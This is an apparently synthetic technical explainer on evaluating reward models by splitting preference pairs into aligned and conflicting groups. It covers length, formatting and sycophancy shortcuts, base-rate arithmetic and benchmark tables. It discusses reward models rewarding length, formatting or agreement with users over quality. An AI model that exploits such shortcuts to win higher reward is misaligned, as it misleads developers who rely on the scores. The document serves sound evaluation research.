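# Stratified and worst-group evaluation of reward models under skewed spurious attributes

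## Reward models, preference accuracy and shortcuts

A reward model is a neural network, usually adapted from a language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Developers use reward models when they need far more judgments than people could give. They usually test a reward model on pairs of answers in which someone has already picked the better one, and count how often the better answer gets the higher number. This count can mislead, because if the better answers in the test pairs also tend to be longer, a model that rewards only length will do well. Stratified evaluation splits the test pairs into groups, for example by whether the better answer is longer, and scores each group separately. Worst-group evaluation uses the lowest of those scores.

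### What the number is for

Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard procedure for fitting a language model to what people want from it. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes the steps. People compare answers, a reward model is fitted to the comparisons, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its answers earn a high reward. A penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are still meaningful.

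Other uses of a reward model take less compute. A developer can draw several answers from the policy and keep only the one with the highest score. The reward model can also label training data. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, took the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as preferred and rejected, and trained policies on the resulting pairs. Both methods shift the output toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers that score highly because of a systematic error.

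### From pairs to scores

The training data are triples: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The model has to produce a number for a single answer, but annotators supplied only comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rate sports teams from match results, connects the two:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

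The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ for this prompt. The function $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a reward for $y_w$ that is 2 higher gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it.

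Training then looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the observed choices probable. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, write the loss in terms of the margin $m_i$, the reward of the preferred answer in pair $i$ minus that of the rejected one:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(m_i), \qquad m_i = r_\theta(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_{l,i})$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs. A pair with a margin of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum, a pair with no margin 0.69, and a pair that the model ranks the wrong way round by 2 adds 2.13. The slope matters too. The pull of a pair on its margin is $1-\sigma(m_i)$, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly pulls at all.

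*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which $r$ measures quality. Every answer has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the biases on two answers has a logistic distribution centred on zero, the Bradley–Terry formula follows. The zero-centring assumption fails if annotators as a group favour longer answers. Their preference then does not average out, and the fitted $r$ reflects length as well as quality.

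### Aggregate accuracy

Aggregate accuracy is the share of the $n$ test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) > r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Random scores give 50% accuracy. Counting correct rankings makes sense because, as Sun and colleagues point out, any reward that orders answers correctly is enough to pick the best one. However, accuracy doesn't reflect the size of the margin or the reason for the ranking.

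Shinoda and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer is long, uses bold text and invents an "autumn hormone", while the other is short and correct. A reward model called FsfairX scored the first −3.0312 and the second −3.0468, so it preferred the wrong answer by 0.0156. Preference accuracy counts this error the same as it would if the margin were 5. One pair also cannot show whether the formatting, the length or something else caused the higher score.

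### Shortcut learning

A model learns a shortcut when it picks up a rule that works on the training data without doing the intended task. The usual example is Waterbirds, an image dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so a classifier that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. The dataset is still in use; *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports tests on it and on a version with corrected labels.

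The background here is a spurious attribute. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a group as a combination $(y, a)$ of a label $y$ and a value $a$ of such an attribute. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups of very unequal size. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, count 4,795 training images, of which 3,498 (73.0%) belong to the largest group, landbirds on land, and 56 (1.2%) to the smallest, waterbirds on land. Those 56 images barely affect an average over all the images, so researchers began reporting the accuracy of the worst group as well.

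Training drifts toward the background because the loss is an average that doesn't explicitly account for the attribute. If the background correlates with the label and is easier to learn, using it reduces the loss fastest. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves this for a simplified network: when the spurious signal is strong enough relative to the real one, the network learns it faster in the early stages. The reliance then persists because images that the background already explains contribute little gradient, and the exceptions are few enough to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks that fitted nearly every training image, including those from rare groups, but still did badly on new images from the rare groups.

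### Why pairs are simpler than birds

Preference data seem to have the same four groups. Store each pair in some order, let the label say whether the first or the second answer is better, and let the attribute say which of them is longer. But the order is arbitrary. Swapping the two answers flips the label and the attribute together:

| Better answer | Longer answer | After swapping | Kind of pair |
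|---|---|---|---|
| first | first | second, second | aligned |
| second | second | first, first | aligned |
| first | second | second, first | conflicting |
| second | first | first, second | conflicting |

So the four combinations collapse into two. In an aligned pair the preferred answer has more of the attribute, and the shortcut "longer is better" gives the right verdict. In a conflicting pair the rejected answer has more of it, and the shortcut gives the wrong one. Nothing is lost in the merger, because a reward model scores each answer separately: as Sun and colleagues note, exchanging the answers only changes the sign of the reward difference, so the model is right in both orders or wrong in both. Waterbirds has no such symmetry. A landbird on land and a waterbird on water are different pictures, and a classifier can do well on one kind and badly on the other. (The merger is also unsafe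 for a language model that reads both answers in one prompt and names a winner, since its verdict may depend on the order.)

The two answers in a pair can also have the same amount of the attribute. In these matched pairs, the shortcut provides no basis for choosing between the answers. For a yes-or-no attribute such as "contains a list", a pair is matched when both answers contain a list or neither does.

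Papers name these subsets differently. Shinoda and colleagues call the aligned pairs the biased subset and the conflicting pairs the unbiased subset. The second name is a little unfortunate, because a set of only conflicting pairs is as lopsided as a set of only aligned ones. If the spurious attribute is length, a model that always picked the shorter answer would get every conflicting pair right. A single aligned pair shows little by itself, since the longer answer may well be the better one. Liu and colleagues observe that such a pair does no harm if the model still prefers the same answer once the surface features are neutralised.

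### Four kinds of shift

Spurious correlation is one of several ways in which a dataset's make-up can lead a model astray. In 2023 Yang and colleagues sorted them into four types, starting from Bayes' theorem. They split an input $x$ into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which bear on the label, and attributes $a$, which do not:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

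The leading factor is the honest signal. Trouble comes from the other two, the attribute term and the label term.

In a *spurious correlation*, an attribute is correlated with a label in training but not in testing, which inflates the attribute term for that label. In preference data, the correlation appears as a surplus of aligned pairs.

*Class imbalance* means that one label is much more common than another in the training data. The Waterbirds dataset has this problem because it contains far more landbirds than waterbirds. Preference pairs don't have it when the reward model scores one answer at a time, because the label only records the order in which someone stored the answers.

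*Attribute imbalance* means that some attribute values are much rarer in the training data than others. Swapping the order of the answers balances "first longer" and "second longer", but it does not balance features of the prompt or of the pair as a whole. For example, coding questions may be rarer than casual chat, and pairs in which exactly one answer has an emoji may be rarer than pairs in which neither does.

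In *attribute generalization*, a value that never occurs in training appears later. This case also applies to reward models, since a policy can produce formats that the annotators never saw. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) effectively tested this by removing every example containing bold text from a preference dataset and training a reward model on the rest. On 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for bold text, the reward model preferred the bold version 57.5% of the time. That is about two standard errors from an even split, so the evidence is modest. If the preference is real, it may come from the language model they built the reward model from, which already favored bold text.

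### Skew in training and skew in testing

A reward model learns the shortcut from skew in the training pairs, and skew in the test pairs hides it. The two datasets are often both skewed, but either can be skewed without the other.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, on which several widely used reward models were trained. An answer was preferred 65.5% of the time when it was the only one in its pair with list-style structure, and 54.4% of the time when it was the only one with jargon.

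A toy model shows how the loss can turn such an imbalance into a reward for structure. Suppose a reward model has a single parameter $w$, which it adds to the score of any structured answer, and a share $p$ of the pairs that differ in structure are aligned, meaning that the structured answer is preferred. The average loss on those pairs is $-p \log \sigma(w) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-w)$, which is lowest where $\sigma(w) = p$. This gives $w \approx 0.64$ for $p = 0.655$ and $w = 0$ for $p = 0.5$. The minimum does not depend on the number of pairs, so a larger sample from the same source only gives a more precise estimate of the same unwanted $w$.

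*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) makes the point more generally, for direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on pairs with the same logistic loss and no separate reward model. The paper describes two ways the shortcut can arise. Preferred answers may have more of the attribute on average, as in the toy model. Or the attribute may be correlated with real differences in quality (longer answers might contain more correct steps), so that training gives it some of the credit for them. Both depend only on the distribution of the pairs, so more data of the same kind does not prevent either one. Adding ties does help. These are pairs of equally good answers in different styles, with the winner chosen by a coin toss. Unlike matched pairs, ties have answers that match in quality and differ in the attribute. In the toy model ties have $p = 0.5$, and they pull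 $w$ back toward zero.

A small skew may be enough for a reward model to learn a shortcut. When Zhang and colleagues added list-favouring pairs amounting to 0.7% of the training data, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the version with a list higher rose from 51.0% to 77.5%. The responses in each added pair differed only in the list, which is a much cleaner signal than ordinary data would give, so the skew needed in practice is probably larger.

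The direction of a skew also has to be measured for each dataset. In all four collections that Zhang and colleagues tabulated, preferred answers were longer on average (192 words against 160 in human votes from the LMSYS Arena, a site where users compare chatbots). Exclamation marks appeared more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones in the Arena votes (18.5% against 15.8%), but slightly less often in a mixture of 700,000 pairs from open datasets (15.4% against 15.9%).

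Test sets are usually held back from the collected data, so they have the same skew as the rest of it. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) describe how an image classifier's average accuracy therefore stays high through model selection and testing, then drops when the attribute no longer correlates with the label. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this by splitting each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the test set, which they could do because they made the pictures themselves.

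Test sets for reward models can be skewed too. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for surface features that separate preferred from rejected answers in RewardBench 2, a widely used test collection. In the subset that tests whether answers stay in focus, length and formatting were associated with the *rejected* answers, which favours models that penalise length over models that reward it. In the subset on following precise instructions, the search found no significant feature among 95 candidates, though it may have missed signals that its feature definitions could not express.

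### The attributes under study

A handful of attributes account for most of the work on reward models.

- Length: Shinoda and colleagues count characters, Bharadwaj and colleagues count tokens (the word pieces that a model reads). *BiasReducer* (2026) defines the bias as running either way, toward longer or toward shorter answers regardless of quality.
- Formatting: bold text, lists and paragraph breaks, which a program can count from the markup.
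- Exclamation marks: a simple count, meant to catch openings such as "Sure!".
- Word overlap with the prompt: the tokens that an answer shares with the prompt, divided by all the tokens in the answer.
- Agreement with the user, or sycophancy: going along with the user's stated opinions instead of answering neutrally. No counting rule captures it, so Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each answer from 0 to 10.

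Whether an attribute on this list is spurious depends partly on what people value in an answer. When Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to add list structure and little else, their human judges favoured the structured versions about as often as the reward models did. Wanting a list is not a mistake, so a group labelled "conflicting" for structure will contain some pairs in which the structure was a real merit of the losing answer.

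## How a skewed test set rewards a shortcut

The share of aligned pairs in a test set determines how much a reward model can gain by following a shortcut. Take a test set in which the two answers of every pair differ in length, with $n_a$ aligned pairs (the preferred answer is longer) and $n_c$ conflicting pairs (it is shorter). If a reward model ranks a share $A_a$ of the aligned pairs and a share $A_c$ of the conflicting pairs correctly, it gets $n_a A_a + n_c A_c$ pairs right. Dividing by the number of pairs gives

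$$\text{Acc} = \frac{n_a A_a + n_c A_c}{n_a + n_c} = \pi A_a + (1-\pi) A_c, \qquad \pi = \frac{n_a}{n_a+n_c}$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. The identity holds for every reward model and every attribute, since it only counts the same verdicts in two batches. It can also take the form $A_c + \pi(A_a - A_c)$, where the bracket is the signed gap. If the base rate rises by 10 points and the group accuracies stay the same, aggregate accuracy changes by a tenth of the gap. A reward model with a gap of 40 points then gains 4 points without any change to the model itself.

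Matched pairs add a third term. If they make up a share $m$ of the test set and the reward model ranks a share $A_m$ of them correctly, then

$$\text{Acc} = (1-m)\big[\pi A_a + (1-\pi) A_c\big] + m A_m$$

Two answers rarely have the same number of characters, so $m$ is close to zero for length. It can be large for a yes-or-no attribute.

The identity also suggests comparing a reward model with a rule that always picks the longer answer. This rule is right only on the aligned pairs, so without matched pairs its accuracy is exactly $\pi$. The baseline takes a few lines of code and no reward model, and a reward model's score is hard to interpret without it. On matched pairs the rule has to guess, so its expected score is $(1-m)\pi + m/2$, which can hide a skew. If pairs that differ in list structure made up a fifth of a test set and had the 65.5% skew of the Skywork sample, a rule that always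 picked the list would score only 53% overall.

### When the shortcut pays

Suppose that a reward model goes by length with probability $s$ and otherwise goes by content, and that its accuracy on content is $q$ in both groups. Going by length is always right on aligned pairs and always wrong on conflicting ones, so

$$A_a = s + (1-s)q, \qquad A_c = (1-s)q$$

Putting these into the identity gives

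$$\text{Acc} = \pi s + (1-s)q = q + s(\pi - q)$$

A verdict based on length is right with probability $\pi$, and a verdict based on content is right with probability $q$. Relying more on length therefore raises aggregate accuracy exactly when $\pi$ exceeds $q$. The signed gap in this model equals $s$, whatever the base rate.

For example, suppose the base rate is 0.8. Model A has $q = 0.70$ and relies on length half the time. Model B ignores length and has $q = 0.72$.

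| | Aligned pairs | Conflicting pairs | Aggregate at π = 0.8 | Aggregate at π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 35% | 75% | 60% |
| Model B | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Length only | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |

At a base rate of 0.8, Model B scores 3 points below Model A even though B judges content better, and the length-only rule scores higher than both. A developer who looked only at the aggregate score would choose A over B, although A does worse than chance when the better answer is the shorter one. The two models tie at a base rate of 0.74, and B scores higher below that.

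Real reward models don't alternate between two rules. They give each answer a single number, so a length bias probably acts more like a bonus added to the score of the longer answer, as in the toy model for list structure. Let the content margin (the content score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one) follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1 in both groups, and let the longer answer get a bonus $b$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, accuracy on content alone is $q = \Phi(\mu)$, and

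$$\text{Acc} = \pi\,\Phi(\mu + b) + (1-\pi)\,\Phi(\mu - b)$$

A small bonus corrects aligned pairs that the model would have got narrowly wrong and causes errors on conflicting pairs that it would have got narrowly right. Close calls make up the same share of each group, so for any $q > 0.5$ a small bonus raises aggregate accuracy when aligned pairs outnumber conflicting ones ($\pi > 0.5$). The bonus that maximises aggregate accuracy is $b^* = \ln\!\big(\pi/(1-\pi)\big)/(2\mu)$, which is zero for a balanced test set and grows with the skew.

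With $q = 0.72$ and a base rate of only 0.6, the best length bonus raises aggregate accuracy from 72.0% to 73.2%, while accuracy on conflicting pairs falls to 59%. At a base rate of 0.8, the best bonus raises aggregate accuracy to 82%, while accuracy on conflicting pairs falls to 27%. Length alone beats content alone only when $\pi > q$, but a mild length bias can raise aggregate accuracy at much lower base rates.

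### Votes from Chatbot Arena, October 2024

Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, October 2024), makes it possible to look for this in real votes. It uses 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 20 chatbots and over 121 languages. The paper's appendix reports accuracy, excluding ties, for 13 reward models and a length-only baseline on subsets of the votes, including one called "shorter won". The reward models date from 2024, so the results are historical.

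| Reward model | All pairs | "Shorter won" |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.56% | 55.81% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.59% | 54.04% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.92% | 39.23% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.37% | 54.67% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.05% | 45.77% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.02% | 39.81% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.00% | 52.43% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.57% | 56.83% |
| *Length-only baseline* | 59.81% | 6.10% |
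| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.28% | 62.65% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.12% | 54.04% |
| Starling-RM-7B-Alpha | 58.93% | 38.59% |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 57.22% | 47.86% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.62% | 54.50% |

On the full set of pairs, five of the 13 reward models score below the length-only baseline. The ranking of the reward models is very different on the "shorter won" subset, where Starling-RM-34B falls from third to twelfth and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward rises from ninth to first. Nemotron is also the only one that scores higher on this subset than overall.

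The paper doesn't define "shorter won" or describe the baseline beyond its name, NaiveVerbosityModel. The name "shorter won" suggests pairs where the preferred answer is shorter, which conflict with the length shortcut, and the baseline's steep drop there fits that reading. If the subset and the baseline used the same measure of length, the baseline should score 0% there, not 6.10%. A plausible explanation is that they use different measures, since an answer can have fewer tokens than its rival but more characters. This probably happens fairly often with so many languages in the data. Ties in length could also contribute.

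This leaves the base rate slightly uncertain. If the baseline is right on every pair outside the subset, its overall score of 59.81% implies a base rate of 57%. If it also errs on 6.10% of those pairs, the base rate is 61%. With 60% as a working figure, the identity gives the accuracy on aligned pairs, which the paper does not report:

$$A_a = \frac{\text{Acc} - (1-\pi)A_c}{\pi}$$

This comes to about 79% for Starling-RM-34B, a signed gap of roughly +39 points, and about 57% for Nemotron, a gap of about −6 points. On a test set with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting pairs, both would score 59% or 60%. Starling's 3.6-point lead in the published ranking therefore comes almost entirely from the surplus of pairs in which the longer answer won.

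Nemotron scores only half a point below the length-only baseline, but these aggregate scores don't reflect how different the two models are. Frick and colleagues also had each reward model rank the 20 chatbots and compared the result with the ranking from human votes. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Nemotron and 0.34 for the baseline. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which has the lowest accuracy in the table, reached 0.95.

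The same data include results for language models that read both answers and name a winner. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with 65.34% of all votes under one set of instructions and 67.33% under another. On the "shorter won" subset, it scored 45.39% and 52.32%, so changing the instructions raised the subset score by about 7 points but the aggregate by only about 2.

The base rate also varies within the benchmark. The length-only baseline gets 61.39% on coding prompts and 57.07% on instruction-following prompts. By language, it gets 61.26% in English, 56.55% in Chinese and 67.37% in Spanish. The Spanish score beats ten of the 13 reward models, though it rests on at most a few hundred votes. A reward model with a large signed gap can therefore seem better in one language than in another just because the preferred answer was longer more often in that language.

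### When the wrong answers are longer

A second part of the benchmark uses correctness instead of votes. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models on five tests with checkable solutions, then paired correct answers with incorrect ones. On these pairs, the length-only baseline scores 48% on MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), 50% on MATH, 48% on GPQA (science), 52% on IFEval (following instructions) and 31% on MBPP-Plus (programming).

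The first four are close to balanced. The programming pairs are skewed the other way, because the incorrect answer is usually longer. A rule that always picked the shorter program would score up to 69%. Of the 15 reward models and language-model judges in the main comparison, only OffsetBias did better on those pairs, with 74%. A model can score high on such a set by penalizing length, just as it can score high on Arena votes by rewarding length, so the direction of the skew matters as well as its size.

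In the correctness data, picking the longest of up to 32 Llama-3-8B answers per prompt gave an average correctness of 44.8% at the best sample size and 31.7% with all 32. A rule that agrees with about 60% of human votes can still select worse answers when there are more to choose from.

### Base rates in newer data

Datasets from 2025 and 2026 range from nearly balanced to almost completely skewed. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), which tries to predict people's choices from a language model's internal activations, is at the balanced end. People preferred the longer reply in 52.9% of its test pairs (interval 51.9% to 53.9%), and the trained predictor beats the length rule by about 12 points, so length alone cannot explain the result. The paper adds that this does not measure how far the predictor relies on length in other ways, which would take comparisons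 between replies of similar length. The caution is sound, because a model can still use a shortcut on a balanced test set even though the shortcut alone does no better than chance there. Model A from the worked example would still get 61% at this base rate.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) is close to the other extreme. It compares ways of assessing quality, using outputs generated at different quality levels, and the intended level determines which output counts as better. Picking the longer output matches that verdict in 99.3% of the original comparisons, while the human judges matched it in 66.9%. A reward model that judged content no better than these people did, but took half of its verdicts from length, would score 83% and so appear far better than them.

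Many papers report average lengths instead of the base rate, which is the share of pairs in which the longer answer wins. The two measures can indicate opposite skews. If the preferred answer is 10 words shorter in nine pairs and 200 words longer in the tenth, preferred answers are 11 words longer on average, but the base rate is 10%. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that preferred answers are about 3 words (16 characters) longer on average, so the skew is probably small, but that average isn't enough to determine the base rate.

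In *PIKA* (2025), a synthetic training dataset, a reward model picked the preferred answer from five candidates for each of 5,000 prompts. Preferred answers were 7.5% longer than rejected ones, and the longest candidate won for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The paper concludes that length is not the dominant factor, which seems fair, but testing a new reward model on these labels will still partly measure its agreement with the old one about length.

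Huang, He and colleagues built a test collection for answers of hundreds or thousands of tokens. In Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, preferred answers average 3,208 tokens and rejected ones 2,741. The difference depends heavily on the kind of task:

| Subset | What decides the label | Preferred (mean tokens) | Rejected (mean tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | language-model judges | 1,463 | 1,013 | 1.44 |
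| Answers from retrieved documents | language-model judges | 995 | 640 | 1.55 |
| Chat | language-model judges | 2,286 | 1,719 | 1.33 |
| Writing | language-model judges | 2,779 | 2,090 | 1.33 |
| Reasoning | a check of the solution | 6,182 | 5,878 | 1.05 |

Preferred answers are 33% to 55% longer where language models chose the winner and 5% longer where a check of the solution did. The tasks also differ, so the judges may not explain the whole gap. Huang and colleagues note that detail is part of what makes a long answer good. Many of the preferred answers also came from large commercial models, while the rejected ones came mostly from smaller models. Outside the reasoning subset, a reward model gets credit only if it scores the preferred answer above three rejected ones, so a length-only rule succeeds only where the preferred answer is the longest of the four. Random scores give 25% accuracy.

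Accuracy figures can understate how much the skew matters in specialist fields. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the winning answers in clinical comparisons were systematically longer, even where the extra length did not improve quality on the criteria that matter for safety. It doesn't report how often the longer answer won, so the base rate is unknown.

### What a gap leaves open

All of the arithmetic for Models A and B assumed that content is equally easy to judge in both groups. Without that assumption, let accuracy on content be $q_a$ for aligned pairs and $q_c$ for conflicting ones. The signed gap becomes

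$$A_a - A_c = s + (1-s)(q_a - q_c)$$

There are now three unknowns and only two measured accuracies. A gap of 50 points could mean that the reward model relies on length half of the time. It could also mean that the model never uses length ($s = 0$) but has 85% accuracy on content in one group and 35% in the other, perhaps because conflicting pairs are harder or contain more labelling errors. A gap of zero doesn't show that the model ignores length. With $s = 0.2$, $q_a = 0.60$ and $q_c = 0.85$, accuracy is 68% in both groups.

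Even accuracy far below 50% on conflicting pairs, like Starling's 39%, doesn't show that length itself is the cause. The reward model may respond to something that often accompanies length, such as formatting or the amount of information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits an answer's win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which is the amount of information in the answer and depends on length. In its controlled experiments, length affected the verdicts through information mass. A reward model that scored answers on information and not on word count could therefore still show a large gap between the length groups. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the extra information was useful to the person who asked.

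The group scores don't make clear whether Starling-RM-34B gained from its apparent length bias, because two models that give opposite answers both reproduce the two group accuracies exactly. With a base rate of 60% and content equally easy to judge in both groups, the model that switches between length and content implies a content accuracy of about 65%, so following length would have lowered Starling's overall accuracy by 2 points. The model with a length bonus implies a content accuracy of about 60%, so the bonus would have raised overall accuracy by almost 3 points.

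More votes of the same kind would make the two accuracies more precise, but they wouldn't separate $s$ from $q_a - q_c$. Because correlations in collected data can mix several features together in this way, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers so that mainly one feature changed. *JudgmentBench* similarly regenerated outputs at a requested word count to reverse which one was longer, but it cautions that this may have changed the quality of the text along with its length.

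## Sorting collected pairs into groups

The easiest way to look for a shortcut is to re-sort pairs that already have labels. This requires no new answers or votes, only the reward model's verdict on each pair and a program that measures the attribute.

1. Measure the attribute in both answers with the same function $f$, for example a character count.
2. Subtract the rejected answer's value from the preferred answer's: $d_i = f(y_{w,i}) - f(y_{l,i})$.
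3. Choose a threshold $\delta \ge 0$ for differences too small to count.
4. Call the pair aligned if $d_i > \delta$, conflicting if $d_i < -\delta$, and matched otherwise.
5. Compute the reward model's accuracy in each group and report it with the number of pairs.

The threshold $\delta$ needs some thought because many pairs barely differ in length. In the dataset behind *Preference learning in shades of gray*, most length differences are close to zero. With $\delta = 0$, a pair whose preferred answer is one character longer counts as aligned, although a length bias could hardly affect it. Suppose a reward model has a gap of 40 points on pairs that clearly differ in length and no gap on near-ties. If near-ties make up half of each group, the measured gap is only 20 points. A relative threshold, such as 10% of the longer answer, also distinguishes 20 extra words in a 50-word reply from 20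 extra words in a 2,000-word essay.

### Two groups or several bins

A two-way split keeps the groups large, but it puts a 5-word difference in the same group as a 500-word one, and people may react to the two differently. In *Cheems* (2025), which covers Chinese reward models, human annotators tended to favour the longer answer when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was strong.

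The lawyers' choices in *JudgmentBench* varied little with the size of the word-count gap. They chose the output that was meant to be better in 64.0% of comparisons in the quarter with the smallest gaps, 67.1% and 70.7% in the middle quarters, and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest gaps. That output was nearly always the longer one, so if length swayed the lawyers, they were probably responding to which output was longer and not to how much longer it was.

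Binning pairs by the size of the length gap can therefore help explain a reward model's errors. If its accuracy on conflicting pairs falls steadily as the gap widens and human agreement doesn't, a length bonus becomes a more likely explanation. However, using more bins leaves fewer pairs in each. *ResponseRank* (2025), which grouped comparisons by length so that annotators' response times would be comparable, tried between 2 and 32 buckets and settled on 8 as a compromise. The choice hardly mattered there, since leaving out the length buckets would have worked about as well.

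### Five attributes on RewardBench

In April 2026, Shinoda and colleagues split RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, by five attributes. They used no threshold, so one extra exclamation mark was enough to put a pair in a group. The table shows their results for three unmodified reward models. It omits the fifth attribute, bold text, because it has too few conflicting pairs to interpret without small-group statistics.

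| Attribute | FsfairX (7B): aligned / conflicting | GRM (2B): aligned / conflicting | INF (70B): aligned / conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 95.14% / 77.93% | 89.94% / 89.34% | 96.72% / 95.70% |
| Paragraph breaks | 93.24% / 75.63% | 92.79% / 90.68% | 97.75% / 93.91% |
| Word overlap with prompt | 79.48% / 82.49% | 92.20% / 89.88% | 97.40% / 95.72% |
| Exclamation marks | 90.78% / 71.13% | 94.33% / 85.57% | 97.87% / 90.72% |
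| *All pairs* | 86.68% | 88.96% | 96.60% |

FsfairX and GRM are 2.3 points apart on all pairs, but their signed gaps on length are 17.2 and 0.6 points. FsfairX dates from 2024, but length bias persists in newer and stronger models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models and still found it.

Shinoda and colleagues don't give the group sizes, but their reported percentages narrow down the possibilities. For length, all the scores are consistent with 885 aligned pairs, 1,210 conflicting pairs, and 315 pairs of exactly equal length. That many ties would be strange in chat data, and they may come from pairs of programs that differ by a single wrong symbol.

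If these counts are right, the base rate for length is 42%, so the skew favours shorter answers, as in Frick and colleagues' programming pairs. FsfairX is right on 85.2% of the pairs that differ in length. It would be right on 88.3% if the base rate were 60% and its accuracy in each group stayed the same.

Shinoda and colleagues apparently did not score their unmodified and length-penalized models on the same pairs for paragraph breaks. The unmodified models' scores fit 222 aligned and 279 conflicting pairs, but one model with a length penalty scores 89.47% on the aligned pairs, which is impossible with 222 pairs (198 correct gives 89.19% and 199 gives 89.64%). Printing the number of pairs in each group would have made this easy to see.

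### Crossing several attributes

FsfairX has a gap of 17 to 20 points on three of the four attributes, but these need not be three separate biases. Longer answers tend to have more paragraphs and more room for exclamation marks, so the groups can overlap. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every character and ignores punctuation, yet it raised FsfairX's accuracy on the pairs that conflict on exclamation marks from 71.13% to 77.32%, so part of the exclamation gap was probably due to length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models usually rely on several correlated spurious features, each of which carries some information about quality.

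Crossing the attributes would separate them in principle. With three levels per attribute (aligned, matched, conflicting), $k$ attributes give $3^k$ cells. The average number of pairs per cell falls by a factor of three with each new attribute, and the rare cells shrink much faster. If a share $p_j$ of the pairs conflicts on attribute $j$ and the attributes are independent, the expected number of pairs that conflict on all of them is

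$$n \prod_{j=1}^{k} p_j$$

The RewardBench percentages imply $n = 2{,}410$, with 97 pairs conflicting on exclamation marks and 257 on word overlap. The cells then empty as follows:

| Attributes crossed | Cells | Average pairs per cell | Expected pairs conflicting on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | 803 | 1,210 |
| + exclamation marks | 9 | 268 | 49 |
| + word overlap | 27 | 89 | 5 |
| + paragraph breaks | 81 | 30 | 0.6 |

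A fifth attribute would bring the number of cells to 243, leaving about 10 pairs per cell on average. If 10% of pairs conflict on each attribute, a test set must have 100,000 pairs to include 100 that conflict on three of them.

Real attributes aren't independent. Long answers usually have more paragraphs, so pairs that conflict on both attributes will be more common than the formula suggests. Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer but has fewer paragraphs will be rarer, so it will be harder to tell which of the two attributes a reward model responds to.

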